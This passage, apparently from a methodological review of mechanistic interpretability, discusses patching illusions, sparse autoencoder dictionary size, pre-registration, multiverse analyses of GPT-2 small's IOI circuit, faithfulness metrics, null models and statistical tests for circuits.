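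**h** + (*p′* − *p*)**v**

A tiny network built to show what can go wrong takes a number *x*, sets three internal units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but always stays at 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

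Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along a direction that combines the first and second units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected first unit supplied the information about the input, and the dormant second unit passed it on to the output. Both patches produce the same output, so the output alone can't distinguish the combined direction from the unit that really carries the signal.

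Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the model needs a signal for whether the indirect object comes first or second. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They searched the MLP in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

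| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

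Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of that effect, and patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers could also find a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so the search method can work. They recommend using the method at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which the signal has to pass, and not relying on the final output alone.

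Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted the basic numbers but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a patch that changes only 4.2% of the answers has clearly failed to find anything, so it should not have fooled anyone. They also pointed out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives that name. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three partial effects of this size could together change the answer.

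In their reply, Wu and colleagues also applied the test to the tiny network. They took the direction of the third unit, which everyone agrees produces the output, and removed the part that cannot affect the output. The patch then moved the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test seemed to reject the genuine direction too. But this result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again, and the same holds for the misleading direction. The test can't tell the two apart in the tiny network because only one direction there can affect the output. It can in GPT-2's MLP, which has hundreds of such directions.

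The remaining dispute concerns an assumption. The MLP may contain two signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch may separate them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in many layers. They also state that their argument treats heads and MLPs as meaningful units. If one may mix activations freely across components, the label "illusory" becomes much harder to justify. Disclosing this assumption lets readers see what the two teams disagree about.

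### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

A claim about an SAE feature often assumes that the network really has that feature. If it does, the size of the dictionary should not matter much once it is large enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete set of indivisible features.

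In one test of completeness, features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) were added one at a time to a smaller SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the network's activations had supplied missing information, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. Features that pointed in a different direction from every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. One of the unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". Both SAEs made larger errors on text where that feature was active, but the increase was about twice as large in the smaller SAE.

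The features in a bigger dictionary may be combinations of simpler ones, so enlarging the dictionary does not necessarily fix this. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn these six features and use two of them to describe a blue square, while a large one might learn all nine combinations and use only one. SAE training rewards using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though the six simpler features are closer to how the network works.

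To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 features of a first one. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check that such breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the matching feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE captured only 55% of the variation among the features, and like the first, it was designed to use few parts. So the experiment shows that many features can be divided, but the parts it found may be no more basic to the network than the whole. The study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs.

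The damage to earlier work depends on what it claimed. If adding an "Einstein" feature makes a model talk about Einstein, that result holds whether or not the feature is indivisible. The damage is much greater for claims that a network does not represent something. An auditor who searched the 768-feature dictionary for "make sure" and found nothing would be wrong to conclude that the network does not represent it. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task instead of seeking one correct size.

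Lin and Liu present both this case and the MLP case as failures of assumptions that earlier papers had left unstated, which is a little unfair. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that features split in larger dictionaries, and had openly conjectured that a large enough SAE might find the true features. But they did not say which of their causal claims would fail if the conjecture were false.

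### The disclosure rule, applied to IOI

The rule that Lin and Liu propose has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. Include a numbered list of identification assumptions in the main text. For each one, explain what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
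4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a clear statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Authors may use any theory of causation. The fourth part is quite lenient, since authors need only name a damaging result and don't have to look for it. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and Liu are stricter and ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption.

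They sketch how the rule would apply to the IOI circuit, using the three patching assumptions from their list. In a fuller version, the abstract could state that 26 attention heads cause GPT-2 small to prefer the indirect object in sentences of this form, by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. It would also name path patching as the strategy, and the main text would list the assumptions. The sketch omits the fourth assumption in this table, but the claim depends on it because the claim covers what the heads do as well as which heads matter.

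| Assumption | A result that would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads include every route to the answer. | Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model has very different effects. | Wang and colleagues found a set of heads for which the gap was nearly as large as the original effect. |
| Interventions reveal only routes that the model normally uses. | A head starts to contribute only after someone disables or patches another. | Wang and colleagues found that backup heads took over when they disabled the name movers. |
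| The logit difference captures the behaviour. | A patch leaves the logit difference alone but makes the model prefer some third word, or a different score leads to a different circuit. | Chen and colleagues got more similar circuits when they required a match on every possible next word. |
| Each group of heads does what its label implies. | Changing the signal from the heads that supposedly turn attention away from "John" does not affect where the name movers look. | Makelov and colleagues traced the name-order signal to these heads. Wu and colleagues found it spread across all the heads of one layer. |

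By these criteria, the first two assumptions fail. The fifth part of the rule then requires a weaker claim: the 26 heads can do most of the task when everything else is held at its average, and the effect of disabling a head may understate what it normally contributes. The evidence on the fourth assumption is less clear. Wu and colleagues found that no single head in the layer could change any answers by itself, and that the two most important heads together changed less than 20%. But they counted only changed answers, so a head that shifted the model halfway towards the wrong name would have scored zero. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a gap should count as failure.

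The evidence against the first two assumptions comes from the original IOI paper, so Lin and Liu are wrong to say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with parallel routes. They also describe the work as patching 10 heads, when the circuit has 26. The later finding about the MLP did not refute the circuit, since Makelov and colleagues relied on the circuit to decide which direction was misleading. In 2022, the rule would mostly have changed where the failed tests appeared, putting them next to the claim they limit.

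### Is the rule worth the trouble?

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering and care only whether a tool works. Lin and Liu answer that the rule covers only papers that use causal language, and that other papers can describe their results without it. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome can measure directly whether the edit worked. Makelov and colleagues accept that such an edit may use a dormant route, because its purpose is to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. Engineers often do want to draw that inference, since they need to know whether a fix will hold on untested inputs.

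However, the exemption lets authors avoid the rule by deleting the word "cause", keeping the word "circuit", and letting readers draw the causal conclusion themselves. According to the smaller audit's coding, most abstracts already make their causal claims implicitly. For the rule to work, reviewers would have to check what a claim implies, not just the words it uses.

In response to the concern that it is too early for such formality, Lin and Liu say they are only asking authors to write down what their interventions already require. Vilas and colleagues similarly argue that even in research that claims to start without any theory, the researcher chooses which components to study and which behaviours to measure, and nobody can examine those choices if they stay implicit. But they also think explanations with gaps are useful so long as researchers mean to fill them. A list of assumptions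 is one way to show where the gaps are.

A stronger version of the objection is that researchers cannot list an assumption nobody has thought of. Researchers found the dormant route in the MLP about a year after the IOI paper, and Leask and colleagues had to invent new techniques before they could test the assumption they examined. Disclosure in 2022 would probably not have exposed either problem. It might have given someone a reason to look sooner, but there is no evidence of this. Lin and Liu offer two suggestive histories rather than a comparison of fields or journals with and without the rule.

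The most practical worry is that authors will paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu want reviewers to separate substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for each method, which seem as likely to cause this problem as to prevent it. The two people who coded abstracts for the audit often disagreed about whether a passage counted as partial disclosure, so reviewers may also struggle to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. The fourth part of the rule offers the best protection if reviewers insist on a result specific to the paper. "Patching may activate parallel pathways" would fit any study of this kind, whereas "We would withdraw this claim if patching the whole MLP had no effect" is specific to one study, and another researcher could check it in an afternoon.

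## Pre-registration and the analyst's freedom of choice

If researchers state what would make them withdraw a claim only after seeing the results, the statement is worth much less. Pre-registration avoids this by having them publicly register a dated plan before they see the data. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures from it, but they remain free to explore beyond it.

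Psychologists usually register their plans on an independent website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which asks about each part of the plan and issues a time-stamped document. A private log, such as a dated lab notebook, can hold the same plan and also protects researchers from their own hindsight, but readers have to take its date on trust.

A registered report adds peer review of the plan and a promise of publication to ordinary pre-registration. Without these, nobody has to approve the plan, and a journal can still reject the paper because its results are negative. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for registered reports in natural-language processing (NLP).

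Machine-learning researchers routinely hold out a test set, a group of examples that they keep aside while building a model and use once to measure its performance. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, explain why researchers should pre-register as well. A test set exposes a model that has learned the quirks of its training examples, but it does not stop researchers from choosing the question or the metric to get a good result. Their example is predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model that only has to predict whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts is right almost 100% of the time, mostly because so few posts do. If the same kind of model has to predict the number of re-posts from the same data, it explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could try both versions and publish only the first without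 misusing the test set. Hofman and colleagues therefore propose registering twice, once before training and again before opening the test set. The first registration covers the question, the data, the metric and the baselines.

### Six choices behind one score

Circuit research gives analysts at least as much freedom. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that researchers make when they measure faithfulness by ablation (disabling parts of a network). The last column of the table shows how Wang and colleagues got the 87% score for their IOI circuit.

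| Choice | Options | The 87% score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or sparse features | Heads |
| What to disable | Whole parts, single connections, or full paths from input to output | Whole heads |
| What to put in its place | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from one other input | An average |
| Where in the sentence | Every position, or only those the circuit specifies | Only those the circuit specifies |
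| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a corrupted one | Remove |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then varied these choices one at a time for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by disabling whole heads, which leaves some connections outside the circuit in place. Disabling the connections instead is arguably fairer, and it raised the typical score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. In a LessWrong post, also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the team put the average at close to 150%. Scores fell when they used values from single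 sentences instead of an average, and again when they disabled heads at every position.

Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. If we average first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, we get 50% and 200%, or 125% overall. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. The average hid large differences between sentences, since some scored over 10,000% and few were close to 100%.

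The problem also affects a circuit that helps a language model name the sport a famous player plays. The researchers who found it had tested it by replacing the values of connections outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues used values from another prompt instead, the circuit's score dropped to zero, apparently because those values pushed the model towards a different sport. They note that this does not refute the original claim, which was only about where in the model the recall happens.

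Some of these choices change the question being asked. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, so the right answer was certain. At each position in a text, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", which requires knowing the position. One connection carries this information, which is the same for every text of that length. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another such text, because nothing changes. It seems essential when the value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the information. Both answers are correct, since whether the connection is needed depends on whether working out the position is part of the task. Three automated search methods had appeared mediocre on this network because the answer key was based on replacement with zero and the methods used a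 different replacement. Once Miller and colleagues made the two match, all three methods scored perfectly.

One reader of the LessWrong post replied that every clearly posed question has a correct kind of ablation, and the team agreed that this was close to their point. But they think researchers often have no clear reason to prefer, for example, an average to values from single sentences. The same difficulty arises outside circuit research. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites work on sparse autoencoders in which settings such as the choice of text affected explanation scores more than the autoencoder's design did.

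### 15,840 analyses of the same behaviour

If reasonable choices can change a score this much, they may also change what a researcher says about the model. Mahale tested this with a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of analysis choices and reporting the spread of results. He again used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven things:

- the objective that guides the search for a circuit;
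- the way of disabling components;
- the altered sentences that supply replacement values;
- the metric for judging circuits;
- the threshold that determines a circuit's size;
- the version of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selected the prompts.

The registered plan had 18,480 combinations of options, with every option taken from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In more than half of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each claim states whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or widely distributed, which gives nine possible claims.

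Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses picked at random lead to different claims. If *N* is the total number of analyses and *n* is the number that lead to a particular claim, then

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the claims. The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. Suppose ten analyses split 4, 3 and 3 between three claims. Then the sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and the flip rate is 1 − 24/90 = 0.73. The modal share, which is the share of analyses that support the most common claim, is 40%.

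Mahale's results were almost the same as in this small example, with a flip rate of 73.2% and a modal share of 41.1%. The most common claim was that the behaviour depends on early layers and a widely distributed circuit. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on late layers and a sparse circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their connections or less. Even the simplest version of the claim, with only two possible statements, had a modal share of 73%, below the 80% that Mahale requires for evidence to be suitable for filing.

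Agreeing on one standard choice would not solve the problem:

| What Mahale held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The way of disabling components | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Mahale had registered three hypotheses with numerical thresholds. The first, that the flip rate would exceed 20%, passed easily. The second, that real circuits would be as consistent as random sets of connections of the same sizes, failed. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the real ones were more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for random ones. In the overall average, real circuits looked less consistent than chance, because the random sets had a flip rate of only 67.7%. Random sets of 1,000 or more connections lowered that average, since they touch every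 head and MLP in the model and so always lead to the same claim. The search methods do find something, though not consistently enough for Mahale's purpose.

The third hypothesis was that the claims would differ more than the circuits' behaviour does. It passed on the registered measure, but the difference fell below the registered threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported the pass because he had registered that measure, and included the results for each circuit size because the pass alone would be misleading.

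The 73% figure probably overstates how often two real analysts would disagree. It weights every combination equally, although analysts tend to copy each other's settings, and just over half of the surviving combinations used the same metric. It also compares circuits of very different sizes. About a third had only 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and accuracy rose with size from about 51% to 95%. A competent analyst would be unlikely to submit a circuit that gets half of the examples wrong. The 27% figure is a better guide for analysts who have agreed on a size, but it is still high for evidence that a regulator is supposed to rely on.

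The study also covered only one model and one task. Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software does not offer every method in the literature. That does not follow, since the missing methods might mostly support the most common claim. He registered a replication on Pythia-160m with 924 searches and specified in advance what would count as success, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

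### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) builds pre-registration into a three-stage procedure. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it, together with the test it must pass, before anyone generates the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and report the effect sizes. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in new conditions without adjusting any settings.

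Bugaud tried pre-registration on simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The mechanism involved dimensions of the memory that stay the same whatever the input. In a test on 300 new networks, using the registered cutoff, 97.8% of the networks predicted to have the property had it, and the prediction identified 92% of all the networks that had it. Editing the weights behind the mechanism caused the expected failure in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

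Thirteen of the 15 hypotheses Bugaud started with failed to meet their registered thresholds. An ordinary paper might never have mentioned these failures. Reporting them lets readers see that the thresholds were hard to meet, and allow for the number of attempts when they judge the two hypotheses that passed.

The procedure suits claims about a whole population of networks. Researchers can train hundreds of small recurrent networks, but training 300 large language models to test a circuit is impractical. For a claim about a single model, such as GPT-2 small, they would have to make the prediction about new inputs or new interventions instead.

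### Registered predictions that failed

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models and tracked whether they followed simple rules, such as continuing "Sue cried because" with "she". One model trained on web text got this right 94% of the time early in training and almost never by the end. Li and Sreedhar thought a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough compared with a competing habit, here writing "he". Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a control had gone wrong. They had also named seven results that would each count against part of their account, and two of these occurred.

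One of the failed predictions became a main finding. Reversing the evidence for a rule in the training text destroyed the rule, as predicted, so adding evidence should have restored it. It never did, even at three times the density that normally sustains the rule. Li and Sreedhar then suspected that some of the new evidence had come too late in training. They added a dated amendment to the plan before testing this, and found that early evidence did not restore the rule either.

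The 8 predictions without a score deserve some suspicion, because a rule for discarding results could be used to hide failures. In this case, the rule discarded at least one success. A middle dose of reversed evidence eliminated the pronoun rule, as the authors had predicted, but they did not count the result because the dose also damaged unrelated abilities.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed memory through the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. A gate controls how strongly each word changes the memory, and in some parts of the model it opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text. Researchers can measure this effect in several ways. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four measures would pick out mostly the same parts of the model as their own probe,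 with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. A team using only one measure would not have discovered that the choice of measure mattered.

Jiang and Zhang also predicted that two of the measures would have a correlation below −0.3. They write that this held in Mamba-2 and failed in Mamba-1, but the smallest of the three Mamba-2 models had a correlation of −0.282, which narrowly misses the threshold. Readers can catch this only because Jiang and Zhang had registered the threshold.

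Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, pre-registered 81 predictions about what goes wrong when researchers merge fine-tuned models, and reported that two of the three main expectations were false. All of these authors chose to pre-register, so they may well be more careful than most.

### Can anyone tell that the plan came first?

A clinical trial starts when the first patient receives a treatment, so it is obvious when to register. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that NLP has no such clear starting point, because the models and datasets already exist and experiments are often quick and cheap to run. Researchers can explore first, register whatever worked, and leave the exploration out of the paper. Requiring registration before data collection would prevent this, but it would allow only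 one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce new data. The reply in their dialogue is that it would be good if the rule pushed researchers to create new test data.

The objection applies fully to work on GPT-2 small, which anyone can run in minutes. Mahale fixed his thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August, so the registered study took less than a week. He also disclosed that he had looked at a small trial run before locking the plan. A trial run is reasonable, provided researchers don't use it to examine the question that the main study will answer. Hofman and colleagues would let researchers check the format of the data and look for missing values before registering, but not examine the relationships they plan to test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) suggests using a trial run to estimate how many experiments a claim about a mechanism will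 need, and then registering the claim with that number of experiments.

Using data that the researchers have not yet seen is a better safeguard. Li and Sreedhar set aside three random seeds for a later replication and have not looked at any results from them, and Bugaud requires registration before the test data exist. Failed predictions are also some evidence that the researchers had not seen the results beforehand, since someone who had would be unlikely to register 12 predictions that turned out wrong.

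The registration dates are less secure than they look. Mahale, like Li and Sreedhar, registered his plan as a tagged commit, which is a labelled snapshot in a system for tracking changes to code. Git, the most common such system, takes the date from the author's own computer, and the author can alter the date, move the label or rewrite the history. Other people's copies might expose such changes if the repository was public at the time, but a tagged commit in a private repository is just a private log that the author published later. There is no sign that any of these researchers backdated anything, though uploading the plan to an independent registry as well would take a few minutes and remove the doubt.

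A registry would record when a researcher submitted a plan, but not whether they had already run the experiment. *Big little lies*, a review of ways to manipulate statistical results, warns that registered plans are often vague, that researchers change their analyses without saying so, and that some write the plan afterwards. A vague plan is probably the bigger risk in interpretability. For example, a plan that says only "We will measure the circuit's faithfulness" leaves open all six choices that Miller and colleagues listed.

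### What if the plan contains a bad measure?

A precise plan can commit researchers to a test that doesn't work. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds in advance for an explanation of a tiny network that checks whether brackets match. The explanation was the trained network itself, with a role assigned to each part, so comparing their weights could only show a perfect match. Two other thresholds required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing components. His planned prediction method worked badly, so he replaced it with one that equals the measured effect by mathematical identity. That left one test the explanation could fail, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the limit. McCann discloses all this, and the tests became informative when he applied them to networks trained from other random seeds, where the correlations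 were only 0.52 to 0.69. But a reader who knew only that the thresholds were set in advance would have had far too much confidence in the three passes.

Li and Sreedhar had a similar problem. Their theory of which rules survive and which vanish depended on a pre-registered method for counting evidence in the training text, but in the web text that method counted no girls' names. A simpler count fits the theory better. Because they devised it after seeing the results, they present it only as a description and leave the test to the runs they have not yet examined.

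One good precaution is to register a positive control, a case in which the test should give a positive result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether language models compute intermediate results that they do not write down. If a model has added two numbers, its activations should track their sum, and if it has subtracted them, their difference. The first version of the test compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference. As a control, Merin applied it just before a model wrote down the result, when the value must be available, and the test failed to detect it. Probes could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy, so comparing accuracies could not show which value the model had computed. Without the control, Merin might have reported the test's failure as evidence that models do not compute these values. Merin then designed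 a new measure, froze it and tried it on two controls that had not been used to design it. It passed both and gave no false alarms in 420 simulated cases, but it still detects a value that is present whether or not the model uses it.

### When to run every analysis

Pre-registration would not have solved the problem with the IOI score. If Wang and colleagues had registered their method in 2022, it would still have given 87%, and disabling connections instead of heads would still have given something near 150%. Pre-registration can show that researchers did not choose an analysis to suit the result, but someone has to run another reasonable analysis to find out whether it would give a similar result.

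A multiverse analysis is most useful when a claim is general, several methods are equally good ways to test it, and running them all is practical. It can mislead when the methods answer different questions. Miller and colleagues would say that replacing a head's output with zero defines a different task from replacing it with an average, so the resulting circuits can disagree without either being wrong. This is a fair criticism of Mahale's design, which combines several ways of disabling components, but it explains little of his result, because the flip rate was still 70.1% among analyses that disabled components in the same way.

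Choosing which analyses to include in a multiverse gives the analyst a new kind of freedom. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that no single multiverse is correct, and that too many alternatives, or badly justified ones, can hide a real effect. It adds that AI tools could generate large numbers of analyses for researchers to pick from, which would make the original problem worse. Registering the multiverse in advance addresses much of this. Mahale fixed the options, the program that wrote the claims and the thresholds before the main run, so he could not drop inconvenient combinations afterwards.

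Researchers can also use the variation in results across settings to improve an explanation. *CIRCUS* (2026) searches for a circuit under many settings and records how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the settings. The frequencies hold only for the settings included, and agreement across all of them could still reflect a shared mistake. Testing a risky prediction on new data protects better against such a mistake and may involve fewer choices. Wang and colleagues' prediction about a second mention of Mary required only a count of how often the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, with no ablation.

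## Statistical tests, null models and uncertainty

Even when a study is pre-registered, researchers need to check that its result is better than the same analysis would give on a null model. A null model is a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that works with almost any interpretability method. A researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculates it for the real network. They then build *B* null models, repeat the whole analysis on each one, and count how many do at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

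*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 2 out of 99 null models match or beat the real network, then *p* = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The added 1s count the real network as one of the draws, so *p* can never be zero. If the real network were another draw from the same family as the null models, *p* would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the real network differs from that family. It is not the probability that the explanation is false, and it is not evidence against alternatives that the null models leave out.

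### What each null model rules out

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" lists several null models besides full randomisation. It recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each is suited to a different question.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a significant result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | The architecture and the input text | The architecture and the words of the input are enough to produce the score. |
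| Random layers, trained word embeddings | What the network has learned about individual words | The word embeddings are enough. |
| One block reinitialised | The rest of the trained network | The score does not depend on what that block learned. |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would do as well as the network's own neurons. |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The method could fit arbitrary labels this well. |
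| Partly trained network | What the network learned early on | The structure was already there at that stage. |

Some of these null models are nearly useless for some methods. Rotated activations are a sensible null for claims about single neurons but not for linear probes, which can usually read a property just as well after a rotation. Shuffled labels are also a weak null for probes, since even a probe on an untrained network can easily score higher than one trained on shuffled labels.

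Researchers tested three kinds of probe against 100 null models each. Probes trained on each layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them in any layer from probes trained on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words.

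The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. The trained word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above its null models. So the model learns something about geography beyond its word embeddings, but comparing it with guessing would have made its layers' contribution look much larger.

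BERT's layers may still learn something about sentiment despite this result. Their advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers, and a larger study might find it significant.

### Testing 144 heads at once

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests each head for a role in some task at the 5% level, and no head has a role, the expected number of false positives is 0.05 × 144, or about 7. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is more than 99.9%.

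Using 20 null models does not prevent false positives when a researcher tests 144 heads. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a head is significant at the 0.05 level if it scores higher than all 20 null models, and about 7 of the 144 would do so by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 2,879 null models, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/2,880. Each randomised network supplies a comparison for all 144 heads, but 2,879 is still a lot of networks.

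Some corrections need fewer null models. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, rather than the chance of even one false positive. If 26 heads, the number in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, each beat every null model, 110 null models would be enough. Another method, common in brain imaging, records only the best head's score in each null model and compares every real head with those scores. A head that beats the best heads of 19 null models has a p-value of 1/20, which already accounts for all 144 tests. This method works best when the heads' scores have a similar spread.

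The same arithmetic applies to the probe experiments. With 100 null models, *p* cannot be lower than 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers requires a value below 0.0042. The part-of-speech finding could not have passed that correction, however large the effect. The geography finding could not have passed a similar one either, but its gap of 25 standard deviations is convincing anyway.

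### Five tests for circuits

The most developed tests for circuits come from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They examined four circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small;
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
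- an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of a word and repeats what followed it;
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

The last two are in toy models. Shi and colleagues also included the known circuits of two networks compiled from programs.

The equivalence test, one of the three strict tests, counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the circuit fails if the data show that the rate lies outside 40% to 60%. The rates were 24% for IOI, 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model would fail, while one that scores far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass.

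For the independence test, Shi and colleagues knocked out the circuit and kept the rest of the model. If the circuit does all the computation relevant to the task, the remaining network's score on each sentence should be unrelated to the full model's. They measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled the pairing many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one connection from that path, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this between 1,000 and 10,000 times to estimate the effect of removing a useless connection. Removing any connection in the circuit itself should change the score more than 90% of these random removals did. The circuit fails if any connection falls significantly short of this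 threshold after a Bonferroni correction.

The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones, which Shi and colleagues built from random paths through the model. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must match the model better than random circuits do significantly more than 90% of the time, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. The partial necessity test works the same way, but compares how much damage knocking out each circuit does. Researchers can make either test harder by changing the random circuits.

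| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency (size of random circuits, as a share of the model) | Pass (30%) | Pass (90%) | Pass (90%) | Pass (30%) |
| Partial necessity, against connections outside the circuit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
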